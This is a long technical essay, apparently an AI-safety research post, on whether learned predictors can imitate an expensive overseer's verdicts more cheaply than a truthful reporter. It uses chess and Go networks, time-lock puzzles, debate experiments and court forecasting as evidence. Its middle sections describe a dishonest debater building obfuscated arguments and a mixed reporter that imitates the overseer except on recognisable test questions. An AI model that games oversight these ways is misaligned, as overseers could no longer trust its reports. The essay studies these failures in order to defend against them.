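A process that nobody can shortcut in full detail may still have features that are easy to predict, but an overseer's verdict need not be one of them. Israeli and Goldenfeld tried many translations and kept the ones that worked, whereas a predictor of verdicts has to answer the same question as the overseer. Some of the features they found also carry almost no information. Rule 110 was the only one of the 256 rules they knew to be irreducible, and its coarse description within that family is rule 0, which sets every cell to 0 after one step. The translation marks only the pattern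 01010, which rule 110 never generates, so there is nothing to mark after the starting row. Israeli and Goldenfeld found no coarse description for 16 rules, including rule 30, and didn't know whether more computing would have produced one.

Finding a shortcut can also take far more computing than using it. For blocks of N cells there are 2^(2^N) − 2 possible two-symbol translations, excluding the two that give every block the same symbol. Israeli and Goldenfeld mapped the reductions between the 256 rules only up to blocks of four. Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, reached blocks of seven on an ordinary laptop with a search that rejects large groups of candidates early. Trying every candidate of that size would have taken around 10^28 years at a millisecond each. The search found 56 new reductions, all with blocks of five or six cells.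 A reduction works for every starting row, so the search, like the training of a predictor, is done once and its result can be reused.

These results may understate how predictable verdicts are, for two reasons. First, Israeli and Goldenfeld required exact agreement, while a learned predictor can be useful even if it disagrees with the overseer on 2% of questions. Second, Israeli and Goldenfeld argue in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* that almost all cellular automata have a coarse description at a large enough scale, because their large-scale behaviour must be very simple. But this argument relies on every cell following the same rule and responding only to nearby cells. A tree of workers who answer different questions and weigh the answers differently has neither property.

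### The amortization gap as a curve

A predictor that does more computing per question can usually agree with the overseer more often, so the amortization gap is more useful to a developer as a curve than as a single figure. For a given overseer and set of questions, the gap D(c) is the lowest disagreement rate that any reporter can achieve with c units of computing per question. A reporter that does no computing has to give the same answer every time, so D(0) is the share of questions with the less common verdict. The curve never rises as c increases, and it reaches zero by 4,096 units, which is enough to run the whole tree.

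The table gives disagreement rates for a reporter that reads random leaves, at one unit per leaf. These rates are upper limits on D(c), because a reporter that also learned from past cases might disagree less often.

| Leaves read | Majority, 70% of leaves agree | Majority, 52% agree | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 48% | 50% |
| 5 | 16% | 46% | 50% |
| 25 | 1.7% | 42% | 50% |
| 400 | about 0% | 20% | 50% |
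| 1,600 | about 0% | 2% | 50% |
| 4,096 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

All three trees take the same amount of computing to run, but only the first can be imitated well with little computing. In the earlier example, the truthful reporter scored 0.050 at a penalty of 0.0001 per unit. It beats every imitator only if D(c) stays above 0.050 − 0.0001c, which is 4.9% at 10 units, 4% at 100 and 3% at 200. This limit reaches zero at 500 units, so the shape of the curve between 500 and 4,096 units doesn't matter. Random reading beats the truthful reporter on the first majority tree, where it disagrees only 1.7% of the time at 25 leaves and the limit is 4.75%, but it never does so on the other two.

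A real set of questions would probably include both easy and close ones. Suppose 90% of questions split the leaves 70 to 30 and the other 10% split them 52 to 48. A reporter that reads 25 leaves disagrees with the tree on about 5.8% of questions and makes nearly three quarters of its mistakes on the close ones. Reading 81 leaves lowers the disagreement to about 3.6%, which is below the limit of 4.2% for that amount of computing, so the imitator beats the truthful reporter. Close questions would have to make up about 12% of the set for the truthful reporter to beat this kind of sampling.

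Nobody can measure D(c) directly, because that would mean trying every possible reporter. A developer can instead train predictors of several sizes and plot how often each disagrees with the overseer. Each point shows a disagreement rate that some reporter of that size can achieve, though a predictor of the same size with more labels or better training might achieve a lower one.

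## Verdicts that resist prediction

For some procedures, such as the parity tree, the curve D(c) stays near 50% until a reporter has done almost all the work. Cryptographers have built more practical procedures of this kind, because they sometimes need an answer that nobody can learn early.

### Squaring a thousand times

*Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto* (Rivest, Shamir and Wagner, 1996) describes a puzzle meant to keep a message unreadable until a computer has worked on it for a chosen length of time. Alice multiplies two secret primes, p and q, to get n, and publishes n with a starting number. The solver squares the starting number, keeps the remainder after dividing by n, and does the same to each new remainder, for t squarings in all. The last remainder reveals the key to the message.

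Suppose p = 11 and q = 23, so n = 253, and the solver starts from 2 and squares 1,000 times, keeping only the remainder on division by 253. The remainders begin 4, 16, 3 (because 256 is 3 more than 253), 9, 81, 236, and the thousandth is 163. Alice can get the same answer with only about 20 multiplications. The answer is the remainder of 2 raised to the power 2^1000, and because she knows the primes, she can replace that huge exponent with its remainder on division by (p − 1)(q − 1) = 220, which is 56. Since 2^8 leaves 3, 2^56 leaves the same remainder as 3^7 = 2,187, which is 163.

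A modulus this small gives no security, because anyone can factor 253 and the remainders start repeating at the 21st squaring. With primes hundreds of digits long, neither shortcut is practical. The puzzle then depends on the assumption that nobody without the primes can find the answer faster than by doing t squarings one after another. Finding (p − 1)(q − 1) from n is provably as hard as factoring n, but nobody has proved the wider assumption. Rivest and colleagues write only that there "seems to be no faster way".

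Extra computers don't help much, since each squaring needs the result of the one before, but a faster computer does. In his 2019 talk *Comments and observations about timelocks and verifiable delay functions*, Rivest congratulated the people who had just solved a puzzle he set in the 1990s. The VDF Alliance, which develops hardware for such problems, reports that its implementations took two months. A computation penalty is measured in units of work rather than hours, so faster hardware matters less here than it does for sealing a message.

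### Delay functions and pseudorandom functions

Someone must prepare a time-lock puzzle using secret primes. *Verifiable Delay Functions* (Boneh, Bonneau and colleagues, 2019) defines a function that anyone can run on any input. It takes t sequential steps, and anyone can check its output quickly. One use is a public lottery that draws its numbers from closing stock prices. A trader who can nudge ten prices at the last second could compute all 1,024 possible draws and choose the best one. If turning prices into a draw takes an hour, she learns the results only after the market has closed.

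Their security definition is close to what the defence by cost needs. The attacker first gets a long preparation period, in which it can compute whatever it likes about the function and store the results. It then receives a random input and has to produce the output in noticeably fewer than t steps, using many processors if it wants. The function is secure if the attacker almost never succeeds. Preparation corresponds to training a learned predictor, and the second stage to the predictor answering a new question. So the definition rules out amortization directly, whereas having many leaves in an amplification tree does not.

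Such functions also require the assumption that, for some simple operation, there is no faster way to get the result of repeating it than to repeat it. The usual candidates are squaring, as above, and a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns any input into a short, random-looking string. Checking the result quickly requires further techniques. *Efficient verifiable delay functions* (Wesolowski, 2018) proposes a construction in which the output and its proof of correctness are each a single number-like element. Boneh, Bünz and Fisch compare it with a rival construction by Pietrzak, which also relies on the assumption that repeated multiplication must be done one step at a time.

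The definition protects only the whole output. An attacker who can't produce all of it might still predict whether its last digit is odd, so a yes/no verdict built this way would need another scrambling step, such as hashing the output and keeping one bit.

A pseudorandom function is instead unpredictable because it combines the input with a secret key to give an output that looks random. Someone without the key can collect outputs for as many inputs as time allows and still predict the output for a new input at most negligibly better than chance. Such functions exist if and only if one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse on a random input. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but decades of failed attacks on standard ciphers have given cryptographers confidence that they do.

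The amount of computation an overseer uses doesn't determine how hard its verdicts are to predict. A majority tree with 1,048,576 leaves and 70% agreement takes a lot of computation to run, but a reporter can predict its verdict from 25 leaves. Computing a yes/no bit from a pseudorandom function takes very little computation with the key, but without the key, even a million labels don't help anyone predict the next one.

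### Hard for whom, and on which questions

A problem is hard in the worst case if every fast method fails on some inputs. It is hard on average if every fast method fails on a large share of the inputs that people draw. No known method can factor a well-chosen product of two 300-digit primes on an ordinary computer. But about 88% of whole numbers have a prime factor below 100, so at most 25 divisions will usually find a factor of a random 600-digit number.

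Only average-case hardness can help a truthful reporter, because training scores a reporter on its average disagreement over the questions in the training set. If one question in 1,000 would force any imitator to run the whole tree, a predictor that gets all of those wrong adds only 0.1 percentage points to its disagreement rate, far less than the 4.9% allowed in the earlier example. Hard questions that come up only after training don't help either, because training has already selected the predictor, and its failure on them is the harm the developer wanted to avoid.

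Secretly flipping some verdicts would make them harder to predict, but it would raise a truthful reporter's error rate as well as an imitator's. Suppose the overseer reports the opposite of its verdict on a secret 20% of questions, chosen with a pseudorandom function so that no imitator can learn which verdicts are flipped. A learned predictor that disagreed with the overseer's original verdicts on 2% of questions would disagree with the reported ones on 21.2%, while a truthful reporter's disagreement would rise from 3% to 21.8%. Flipping a share s of verdicts at random multiplies the difference between any two reporters' disagreement rates by 1 − 2s. Here the gap shrinks from 1 percentage point to 0.6, and it would vanish if half the verdicts were flipped.

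The truthful reporter could do well only because the verdict was linked to the truth, and the scrambling removes that link. If the developer uses the key to undo the flips before scoring, training is the same as it was without the scrambling.

A verdict that is hard to predict because the question itself is hard can still be correct. "Is the thousandth remainder odd?" has a true answer, and an overseer who knows the primes gets it right. But a truthful reporter can read the answer off the model only if the model has already computed it, and a model that forecasts transit ridership has no reason to have done a thousand squarings.

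Encrypted text, the example Christiano, Cotra and Xu used in 2021, has the same drawback, because both the truthful reporter and the simulator may fail on it.

A question that nobody can answer may have a verdict that is very easy to predict. Suppose the camera in the vault shows a phone on the floor displaying a coded message, and the owners ask whether the message mentions a buyer for the diamond. Neither the owners nor the model has the key to the code, so a truthful reporter has no answer to give. The owners will say they can't tell, or guess from the circumstances, and a predictor can learn to say the same.

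### A flaw that nobody can find

Debate produces a version of this problem without deliberate encryption. Barnes and Christiano tested debates with human debaters and judges in *Debate update* and found that a dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. They call this the obfuscated argument problem.

Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has publicly factored. Quick tests show that it isn't prime. The dishonest debater claims that it is prime and splits the claim in two: it has no prime factor below some number X, and none above X. The honest debater knows one of these must be false, but she can't say which without knowing something about the factors. If she guesses, the dishonest debater splits the range again.

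Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate, because a judge could learn to distrust arguments of that type. They were more worried by ordinary physics problems, including ones about an iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string, because they could construct such arguments for every question they studied. The dishonest debater picks a plausible subclaim that would be true if the wrong answer were right and has about an even chance of being true otherwise. He assumes it and adds more of the same kind until several of the reasonable-sounding claims he is building on are false, though he doesn't know which ones.

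An honest argument can look much the same as a dishonest one. In one honest argument tree, the researchers had about 30 nodes after expanding less than half of the branches. The largest disagreement at any leaf was between roughly 100% and 96% confidence, and the judge often needed to be at least 99% sure to side with the honest debater. One debater says a flaw is unlikely and the other says there must be one somewhere. Every step the judge checks in the honest argument is correct, but so is almost every step he checks in the dishonest one.

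Suppose a dishonest argument has 4,096 steps and one of them is wrong. A judge who checks 25 steps at random finds the error 0.6% of the time. If he accepts every argument in which he finds no error, he accepts this one 99.4% of the time, and a predictor that always predicts acceptance is right equally often with almost no computation. The verdict of an overseer who could find the error might be very hard to predict by searching, but the judge in the actual debate can't reliably find it.

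The case is especially relevant because the model may know the right answer without being able to turn that knowledge into steps a layperson can check. It can run the primality test, or recognise from experience that the iceberg answer is wrong. Barnes and Christiano point out that experts are justified in being 90% confident far more often than they can write down a checkable argument for that confidence. They had hoped debaters could show that a huge argument was sound by exploring a small part of it. They concluded that judges can trust an argument only if random checking would find its flaws, either because the argument is small enough or because it can survive a few errors.

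### Asking for probabilities

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* changes the honest debater's task. Alice, the prover, still splits the question into subclaims, but Bob, the estimator, now gives a probability for each subclaim instead of naming the false one. Alice then has to pick a subclaim and say whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. They repeat this on the chosen subclaim until it is small enough for a human to judge. In each round, Alice earns a reward if she correctly predicted which way Bob's estimate would move, and loses if she didn't.

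Suppose Alice claims that RSA-2048 is prime and splits the possible factors into ten ranges, claiming for each that it doesn't contain the smallest factor. As far as either she or Bob can tell, the smallest factor is equally likely to be in any of the ranges. Bob is certain that exactly one of the ten claims is false, so he gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice picks a range and says 90% is too low. If someone could now check that range, she would gain 0.1 nine times in ten and lose 0.9 one time in ten. Her average gain is zero because she doesn't know which claim is false. In the older form of debate, Bob would have lost unless he guessed the right range.

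The paper proves that Alice secures a certain minimum average reward by answering honestly, however much computing Bob uses, if she can answer every subclaim she raises and her arguments are stable in a sense explained below. It also proves that for any strategy Alice adopts, some Bob who needs only moderately more computing than she does can limit her average reward to an amount roughly proportional to how often her answers are right. Together, these results mean that Alice answers nearly all questions correctly when her strategy is the best available against a Bob who adapts to it. If no stable argument exists, Alice's reward falls below a known threshold, so a developer can see that training has failed.

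Stability limits how much small error rates in the subclaims can affect the conclusion. An argument is ρ-stable if giving each subclaim up to an ε chance of being wrong changes the conclusion with probability at most ρ × ε, however the errors are correlated. Suppose eight of twelve studies find that a drug works, and the argument concludes that most of the studies find this. Overturning the conclusion requires at least two of the eight to be wrong. In the worst case, the errors fall on exactly two of the eight, chosen at random. Each then has a one-in-four chance of being wrong and the conclusion always changes, so ρ is 4. A proof that needs all twelve of its steps has ρ = 12, because one wrong step is enough to overturn it. Parity over twelve subclaims also has ρ = 12, because one wrong answer flips it.

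The rewards grow by a factor of ρ in each round so that an honest Alice can make up her earlier losses once human judgement comes in. With three levels, training needs on the order of 4^3 = 64 debates for a useful signal from the drug argument, compared with 12^3 = 1,728 for the proof. A true claim with only unstable arguments loses. The paper treats this as the safe way to fail, since the protocol can't distinguish such arguments from obfuscated ones.

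The theorem has practical limits. The bound on Bob's computing contains a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per step, and for q = 12 that is about 69 billion. The proof constructs Bob by a procedure that needs the correct answers at every stage, so it shows that a good Bob exists but not that training would find him. The July 2026 version corrects an earlier preprint whose main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability. The new definition uses each subclaim's overall chance of error instead of conditional probabilities. It is still an open question whether stability is necessary.

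Prover-estimator debate makes the overseer right more often, but nothing in it makes the verdict harder to guess, which is a problem for a developer who relies on the overseer's reasoning taking a lot of compute. Stability probably makes the verdict easier to guess. When a conclusion survives many small errors, a reporter can often predict it from a few subclaims, as in the majority tree with 70% agreement, and the paper notes that stability removes the need to search the full tree. The protocol rejects the arguments most like parity, where a predictor would do worst.

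### Questions that would protect a truthful reporter

A question favours the truthful reporter over every imitator if its verdict is hard to guess, the overseer answers it correctly, and the model's own knowledge makes the answer easy. The squaring puzzle does not meet the third condition, and the coded message on the phone meets none of them. The obfuscated argument does not meet the second because the judge gets it wrong, even though the model may know the right answer.

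One can construct a question that passes. Suppose the vault's trusted operator flips a coin to decide whether to type an order to unlock the door or an order to keep it shut, and the console encrypts the order before displaying it. The owners then ask the reporter which order she typed, and the operator supplies the correct answer as the label. Someone who sees only the footage would have to break the cipher to answer. But the model may track the console's tiny vibrations to predict how the camera shakes, and these vibrations may reveal which keys she pressed. A truthful reporter can then look up the answer in the model, while a reporter that reasons from the footage as a viewer would is right half the time.

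The overseer in this example does almost no computing. She knows what she typed, but the owners and their imitators don't. So a protective question needs an overseer who can learn the truth in a way that imitators can't easily copy, and long deliberation is only one possible way. The example also works only if the model has picked up the vibrations, which the operator can't verify in advance.

Fairly few such questions might be enough. In the earlier scoring example, the truthful reporter scored 0.050 and the more accurate predictor 0.021. If the developer replaces some of the questions with protective ones, on which the predictor can only guess, the truthful reporter scores better once the protective share exceeds about 5.7%.

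A mixed reporter would undo this by using the predictor on ordinary questions and looking up the truth only on the protective ones. With 6% protective questions it would score about 0.021 again, against 0.048 for the always truthful reporter, provided it could tell the two kinds apart with little computation. Questions about coded orders are easy to recognise. A penalty on complexity might discourage the mixture, but it would also penalise the truthful reporter for its dictionary. Without a workable penalty, the protective questions would have to look just like the ones the developer cares about, such as whether the diamond is still there, and the developer would have to find them by experiment.

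## Networks trained to stand in for slow algorithms

Nobody has measured the curve D(c) for an amplification tree, but researchers have measured something close to it for game-playing programs. A strong chess or Go program searches through thousands of possible continuations before each move. A neural network can learn to output a similar move in one pass, without searching. The difference in their playing strength shows how much of the search the network has learned to replace.

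Both games use Elo ratings. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should win about 75% of the time, and one rated 400 points above should win about 91%.

### Go and chess without the search

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned Go only by playing itself. Its network takes a board position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. A tree search uses these outputs to choose which continuations to explore, 1,600 per move in training, and produces better move probabilities. Training then adjusts the network to match the result of the game and the search's probabilities, which makes the network a learned predictor of its own search.

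With five seconds of search per move, the finished program was rated 5,185, while the network alone was rated 3,055. If the Elo formula holds over such a large gap, the network would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program. But a single pass through this 2017 network was only 89 points weaker than AlphaGo Fan, the version that beat the European champion in 2015 by searching on 176 graphics processors. The network was still far behind its own search because each improvement in the network had also improved the search.

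An amplification tree whose workers are copies of the model in training would also improve as the model does. For an overseer that stays the same, a chess experiment with a fixed teacher is a closer comparison. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took 10 million games from the website Lichess. For each legal move in each position, they ran Stockfish 16, then the strongest chess engine, for 50 milliseconds to estimate the chance of winning after that move. This produced 15.3 billion labels, which would have taken 8,864 days to compute without parallel processing.

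They then trained transformers, the kind of network behind language models, to predict the label from the position and the move. The largest had 270 million parameters. It plays by scoring every legal move once and picking the best, without examining any replies. Memorization can't explain the results, since only 1.33% of the test puzzles' starting positions were in the training data.

| Player | Searches when playing | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
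|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 9 million parameters | No | 2,025 | 88.9% |
| Transformer, 136 million | No | 2,259 | 94.5% |
| Transformer, 270 million | No | 2,299 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish 16, 50 ms per move (the teacher) | Yes | 2,711 | 99.8% |
| Leela Chess Zero, scoring each move once | No | 2,418 | 95.9% |
| Leela Chess Zero, 400 simulations | Yes | 2,858 | 99.6% |

The largest transformer is 412 Elo points behind its teacher, Stockfish, so it should score about 9% in games against it. The transformer fails on 4.6% of the puzzles and Stockfish on 0.2%. Larger networks did better, but the gains shrank: going from 9 to 136 million parameters added 234 points, and doubling the size from there added 40. Ruoss and colleagues didn't know whether more scaling would close the gap. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that follows AlphaGo Zero's method, has a similar gap of 440 points between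 its network alone and its network with search.

In tests with networks of about 9 million parameters, the network trained with the best method chose Stockfish's top move in 63% of positions and solved 83% of the puzzles. These figures don't translate directly into a rate of disagreement with an overseer's yes/no verdicts. Many chess positions have several good moves, so a network can often differ from Stockfish and still choose a good move, but if it differs from an overseer on a yes/no verdict, one of them is wrong.

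The transformer's rating also varied with its opponents, at 2,895 in fast games against people on Lichess and 2,299 against bots. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that people resign lost positions whereas bots play on, that the two groups' ratings may not be comparable, and that bots may punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely. If bots do punish these mistakes more, testing against weak opponents would make the amortization gap look smaller than it is.

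A predictor can only learn what its labels record. Stockfish's labels gave every forced win the same score of 100%, so the network couldn't distinguish a win in three moves from a win in five. As a result, it sometimes played aimlessly in won positions and failed to finish the game. When its top five moves all scored above 99%, the researchers used Stockfish's choice instead, so the results against people and bots include a little help from Stockfish.

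### Newer chess networks and deeper puzzles

Networks have since become stronger while using less computation per move. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained a network of 191 million parameters on Leela's self-play games, in which a search had examined 600 positions per move. The network treats each square as a unit and learns how the squares relate in a given position. When it scores every legal move, the network has a rating of 2,466, solves 97.2% of the puzzles, and uses 152 billion arithmetic operations per move, compared with 427 billion for the 270-million-parameter transformer.

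Chessformer can also choose a move in a single pass, which takes 7.6 billion operations, 56 times fewer than the 2024 network. Playing this way, it is rated 2,374, about 75 points above the 2024 network, though each rating has a margin of error of about 37 points. A developer who had used the 2024 network to estimate D(c) for chess would have greatly overestimated how much computing a good predictor needs. The same could happen with an overseer if a better-designed predictor appears after the developer has decided that the amount of computing the overseer uses protects it from being predicted.

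The remaining weakness is in positions whose solution is many moves deep. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, tested the single-pass network on positions with a forced checkmate. It solved 99.9% of mates in one, 98.8% of mates in two, 92.6% in three, 77.2% in four and 58.0% in five. The drop is only partly due to longer puzzles having more moves to get right. The correct first move of a mate in five leaves a mate in four. If those positions are as hard as the mate-in-four test positions, the network finds the first move of a mate in five only about 75% of the time (58.0 ÷ 77.2), compared with 99% for a mate in two.

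Miłosz and colleagues trained the network further by having it play itself without search for about 2,000 steps, which raised its score on mates in four to about 81% and its overall strength by at most 17 rating points. A version they trained on puzzles alone improved from 93.9% to 96.8% on the puzzle set but lost 258 rating points, so puzzle accuracy was a poor guide to playing strength. Similarly, training a reporter to match the overseer on one set of hard questions might make it worse at matching the overseer elsewhere.

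In 71% of the puzzles the original network failed, the right move was its second choice, so a short search over only its top two moves would have included the answer. A reporter that guesses first and then checks a few possibilities may therefore be a greater threat to the defence than one that only guesses.

Chess ratings for these networks come mostly from online games and matches between programs, and Miłosz and colleagues warn that such ratings don't establish grandmaster strength. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that the same network, without search, won all five games against a person rated above 2,100. That is far too few games, against too weak an opponent, to show whether the network plays at grandmaster strength.

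### Exchange rates between training and run-time computing

These comparisons show how much strength a network loses without search. Another approach is to fix the strength and measure how much extra training it takes to replace a given amount of search. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) did this for Hex, a game in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a board. Jones trained about 200 networks by AlphaZero's method, the general form of AlphaGo Zero's, and varied the number of positions they searched from 1 to 512 when playing on a 9×9 board.

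Each tenfold increase in training computation let the program play equally well with about one-fifteenth as much search, until it examined only a single position. At this rate, replacing a 512-position search takes about 200 times as much training. Jones was surprised that training could so easily substitute for search, having expected search to need much less computation for the same improvement in play. Jones's explanation is that a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve the network's play over all the positions it might meet.

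*Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023), a report from Epoch AI, repeated and extended the Hex experiment. For weak players, 10 times as much training replaced about 40 times as much search. For strong players, 40 times as much training replaced about 13 times as much search. Near perfect play, more training could no longer replace search, because larger networks still had to search more positions to reach that level.

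This helps the defence where the overseer is nearly always right and the predictor has to match it almost exactly. It helps less in the scoring example, where a 10-unit predictor with any disagreement rate below 4.9% beat the truthful reporter.

Villalobos and Atkinson also examined methods for language and image models, such as removing unneeded weights or training a small network on more data. They estimate that one such method usually cuts either training or run-time computing by about a factor of 10 and increases the other by somewhat more than that. Combining methods might cut one of them by a factor of 100 to 1,000. The exception is tasks where a program can check each answer with little computing. For these, a developer can generate many answers and keep one that passes, using about a million times as much run-time computing in place of 1,000 times as much training.

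Newer language models give a similar rate. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), examines how much text models must generate to reach 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. A model trained with a tenth of the computation needed 1.6 million tokens (word fragments) instead of 111,300. That is about 14 times as many, or 1.2 orders of magnitude, although MIRI gives the difference as 1.4.

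These rates give a rough limit on how much of an overseer's computation training can replace. In the earlier example, replacing a 4,096-unit tree with a 10-unit predictor cuts the computation per question by a factor of about 410. At Jones's rate, this takes about 170 times as much training computation, and the saving is within the range that Villalobos and Atkinson think possible. For the tree with 1,048,576 leaves, training would take about 19,000 times as much computation, and the saving would be a factor of about 105,000, roughly 100 times the top of their range. If these rates carried over, training would start to fall short of matching an overseer that used more than about 1,000 times the predictor's computation per question.

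That figure is a weak basis for trusting an overseer. The exchange rates hold quality fixed, but a predictor can beat a truthful reporter and still be worse than the overseer. They also assume that extra run-time computing improves the answer. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) trained a chess network with limited computing and found that the first 10,000 searches per move added 1,456 rating points, while the next 90,000 added 137. An overseer that uses ten times as much computing may reach nearly the same verdicts, leaving a predictor little more to learn.

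### Shortcuts through a hundred steps

A search program can stop early with a decent move, but other procedures give no useful answer until the last step. A finite automaton, for example, has a fixed set of states and reads a sequence of symbols, each of which moves it from one state to another by a fixed rule. The obvious way to find its final state after 100 symbols is to take 100 steps in order. A transformer with a few layers can't do this directly, because each layer is one step of sequential computation.

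*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) proved that a transformer can simulate a finite automaton with fewer layers than the automaton takes steps. Suppose a lift with three floors reads the symbols "up" and "down" and stays where it is if it can't move. Each symbol can be written as a table that gives the next floor for every starting floor, so "up" is (2, 3, 3) and "down" is (1, 1, 2). "Up" followed by "down" gives the table (1, 2, 2), which means that a lift starting on floor 1 or 2 ends where it began, and one starting on floor 3 ends on floor 2. A network can combine the tables without knowing where the lift started.

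A network can therefore combine all neighbouring pairs of symbols at once, then pairs of the results, and so on. A hundred symbols take seven rounds. For many automata, the number of layers doesn't need to grow with the length of the sequence. Liu and colleagues use a 1965 theorem by Krohn and Rhodes to break such automata into simple counters and resettable memories, each of which takes one layer. To compute parity, one layer adds up all the ones and then checks whether the total is odd. The method fails only for automata whose symbols can shuffle the states in sufficiently complicated ways, for example by putting five states into any order. For these, a constant number of layers is impossible unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false.

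The shortcut reduces the number of sequential steps, but not the total computation. Following the lift one step at a time takes 100 table lookups. Combining 100 tables in pairs takes 99 combinations of three lookups each, or 297 lookups. A penalty on total computation would favour the step-by-step method. The depth penalty that Hubinger suggested would favour the shortcut, and would make it easier for a simulator to imitate a long chain of reasoning. The network still has to read every symbol, so the shortcut for parity wouldn't help a reporter that had to work out all 4,096 leaf judgements first.

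Liu and colleagues then tested whether ordinary training finds such solutions. They trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on random sequences of 100 symbols from 19 automata. For every automaton, the best model from 20 training runs was over 99% accurate on new sequences of the same kind. Training was unstable, though, and accuracy sometimes fell as training continued.

The trained networks did much worse when the sequences changed. On the odd-or-even task, accuracy dropped as the share of ones moved away from the 50% used in training, with more errors at unfamiliar counts. Only about one in 1,000 random sequences of 100 symbols has more than 65 ones, so training gives a network little chance to learn that 80 is even. Accuracy also dropped sharply on longer sequences. Recurrent networks, which update a stored state after each symbol, stayed perfectly accurate on the same tests. So did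 transformers that Liu and colleagues trained to output each intermediate state and to concentrate on recent states.

An average accuracy above 99% therefore did not reveal the failure. A reporter with a low disagreement rate on twelve-level trees might be just as fragile, and a developer could find out only by testing it on deeper trees or on questions with an unusual mix of leaf answers.

### Storms missing from the training data

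Traditional weather forecasting programs divide the atmosphere into a grid and solve the equations of physics step by step on a supercomputer. Networks such as FourCastNet instead train on ERA5, a reconstruction of decades of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model, and produce a forecast in seconds. They therefore imitate the weather record rather than a particular forecasting program.

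Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested how the weather model FourCastNet handles storms stronger than any in its training data. They trained one version on all the data from 1979 to 2015 and another on the same data without tropical cyclones of Categories 3 to 5, the strongest on the five-point scale, then tested both on Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023. The two versions were about equally accurate on the world's weather overall, but the second couldn't extrapolate from weaker storms to forecast the Category 5 storms accurately.

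Other versions were trained without strong storms from just one ocean basin, either the North Atlantic or the western Pacific. They could still forecast Category 5 storms in that basin with some skill, apparently because they had learned from similar storms elsewhere. This suggests that a predictor of an overseer's verdicts might handle a new subject if its training included verdicts with the same structure on other subjects, but would do much worse on a type of question that was missing from all of them.

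### Where an overseer differs from an engine

All these networks learned a fixed relation between inputs and answers, and a predictor of an overseer's verdicts would do the same. The main difference is how many labels are available. Stockfish labelled 15.3 billion moves at 50 milliseconds each. If people judge the leaves of a 4,096-leaf tree at one minute each, a single verdict takes about 68 hours of work, and 15.3 billion verdicts would take about 119 million years. Even an overseer made entirely of AI models couldn't produce that many labels at a reasonable cost.

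Chess networks need a lot of data. When Ruoss and colleagues used only 10,000 games, which is roughly 15 million labels, networks with 7 million parameters or more began to overfit. The earlier example has 10,000 verdicts, about 1,500 times fewer. But the chess networks were trained from scratch, while a reporter would be part of a model that has already learned a great deal about the world and how people judge. The reporter may therefore need far fewer labels, but experiments on games can't show how many.

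The inputs differ too. A chess position fits in 77 symbols and contains nearly everything that matters to the result. A question about a transit plan has no fixed form, and the right verdict may depend on documents, prices or events that were not in any earlier case. A chess engine can also label any position, so a developer can look for a network's weak spots and add training data there. With a slow overseer, fixing each weak spot requires more expensive verdicts.

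These differences all make an overseer harder to predict than a chess engine, but chess is harder in one respect. A chess opponent looks for positions that the network misjudges, and a single bad move can lose the game. When a reporter is trained on an ordinary set of questions, nothing searches for its errors, so a predictor with a few serious blind spots can still get the best score. Something may search for those errors later, as in the vault example, where the system's own search tends to find the cases that the reporter gets wrong.

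## Forecasting human decisions without following the deliberation

Courts and juries are expensive overseers too, because several people must take in a large body of evidence and argue about it before returning a verdict that is often a single word. Researchers can't request billions of verdicts from a court, as Ruoss and colleagues did from Stockfish, but they have used court records, which go back centuries, to forecast decisions from facts that take seconds to look up.

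A forecaster's accuracy means little without the base rate, which is the accuracy of always giving the more common answer. If a court overturns 63% of the rulings it reviews, the base rate is 63%, so D(0) is 37%.

### Six facts about a Supreme Court case

In *Competing Approaches to Predicting Supreme Court Decision Making* (2004), Martin, Quinn and colleagues tried to forecast every case before the US Supreme Court in the term that began in October 2002. For each of the 628 cases that the same nine justices had decided together since 1994, they recorded six facts: the region (circuit) it came from, the area of law, the type of party appealing, the type of party on the other side, whether the lower court's ruling was liberal or conservative, and whether the appeal claimed that a law or practice was unconstitutional. They used these records to build classification trees, which are flow charts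 that ask simple questions about a case and end in a forecast. The trees do not use precedent, the text of statutes or the justices' explanations.

The trees were compared with 83 legal experts, 38 of whom had clerked for a Supreme Court justice. Each expert forecast one or more cases in their own field and could consult anything. The trees predicted 51 of 68 case outcomes correctly (75.0%), while the experts were right in 101 of 171 forecasts (59.1%). The experts were slightly better at predicting the votes of individual justices, at 67.9% against 66.7%. The trees probably did better on outcomes because they were much better at predicting Justice Sandra Day O'Connor's vote, which often decided the case.

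Martin and colleagues didn't report how well a constant guess would have done. Katz, Bommarito and Blackman (2016), in *A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court*, found that the Court reversed the lower court in 63% of cases over 35 recent terms, so always guessing "reverse" would probably have matched the experts. The trees beat that figure by 12 points, but on only 68 cases. A forecaster with a true accuracy of 63% would get 51 or more of them right about 3% of the time. The experts' score rose to 65.6% when Martin and colleagues took the majority view on each case and left out seven cases where the experts split evenly. Martin and colleagues also had to correct the forecasts they first posted online because of a software bug.

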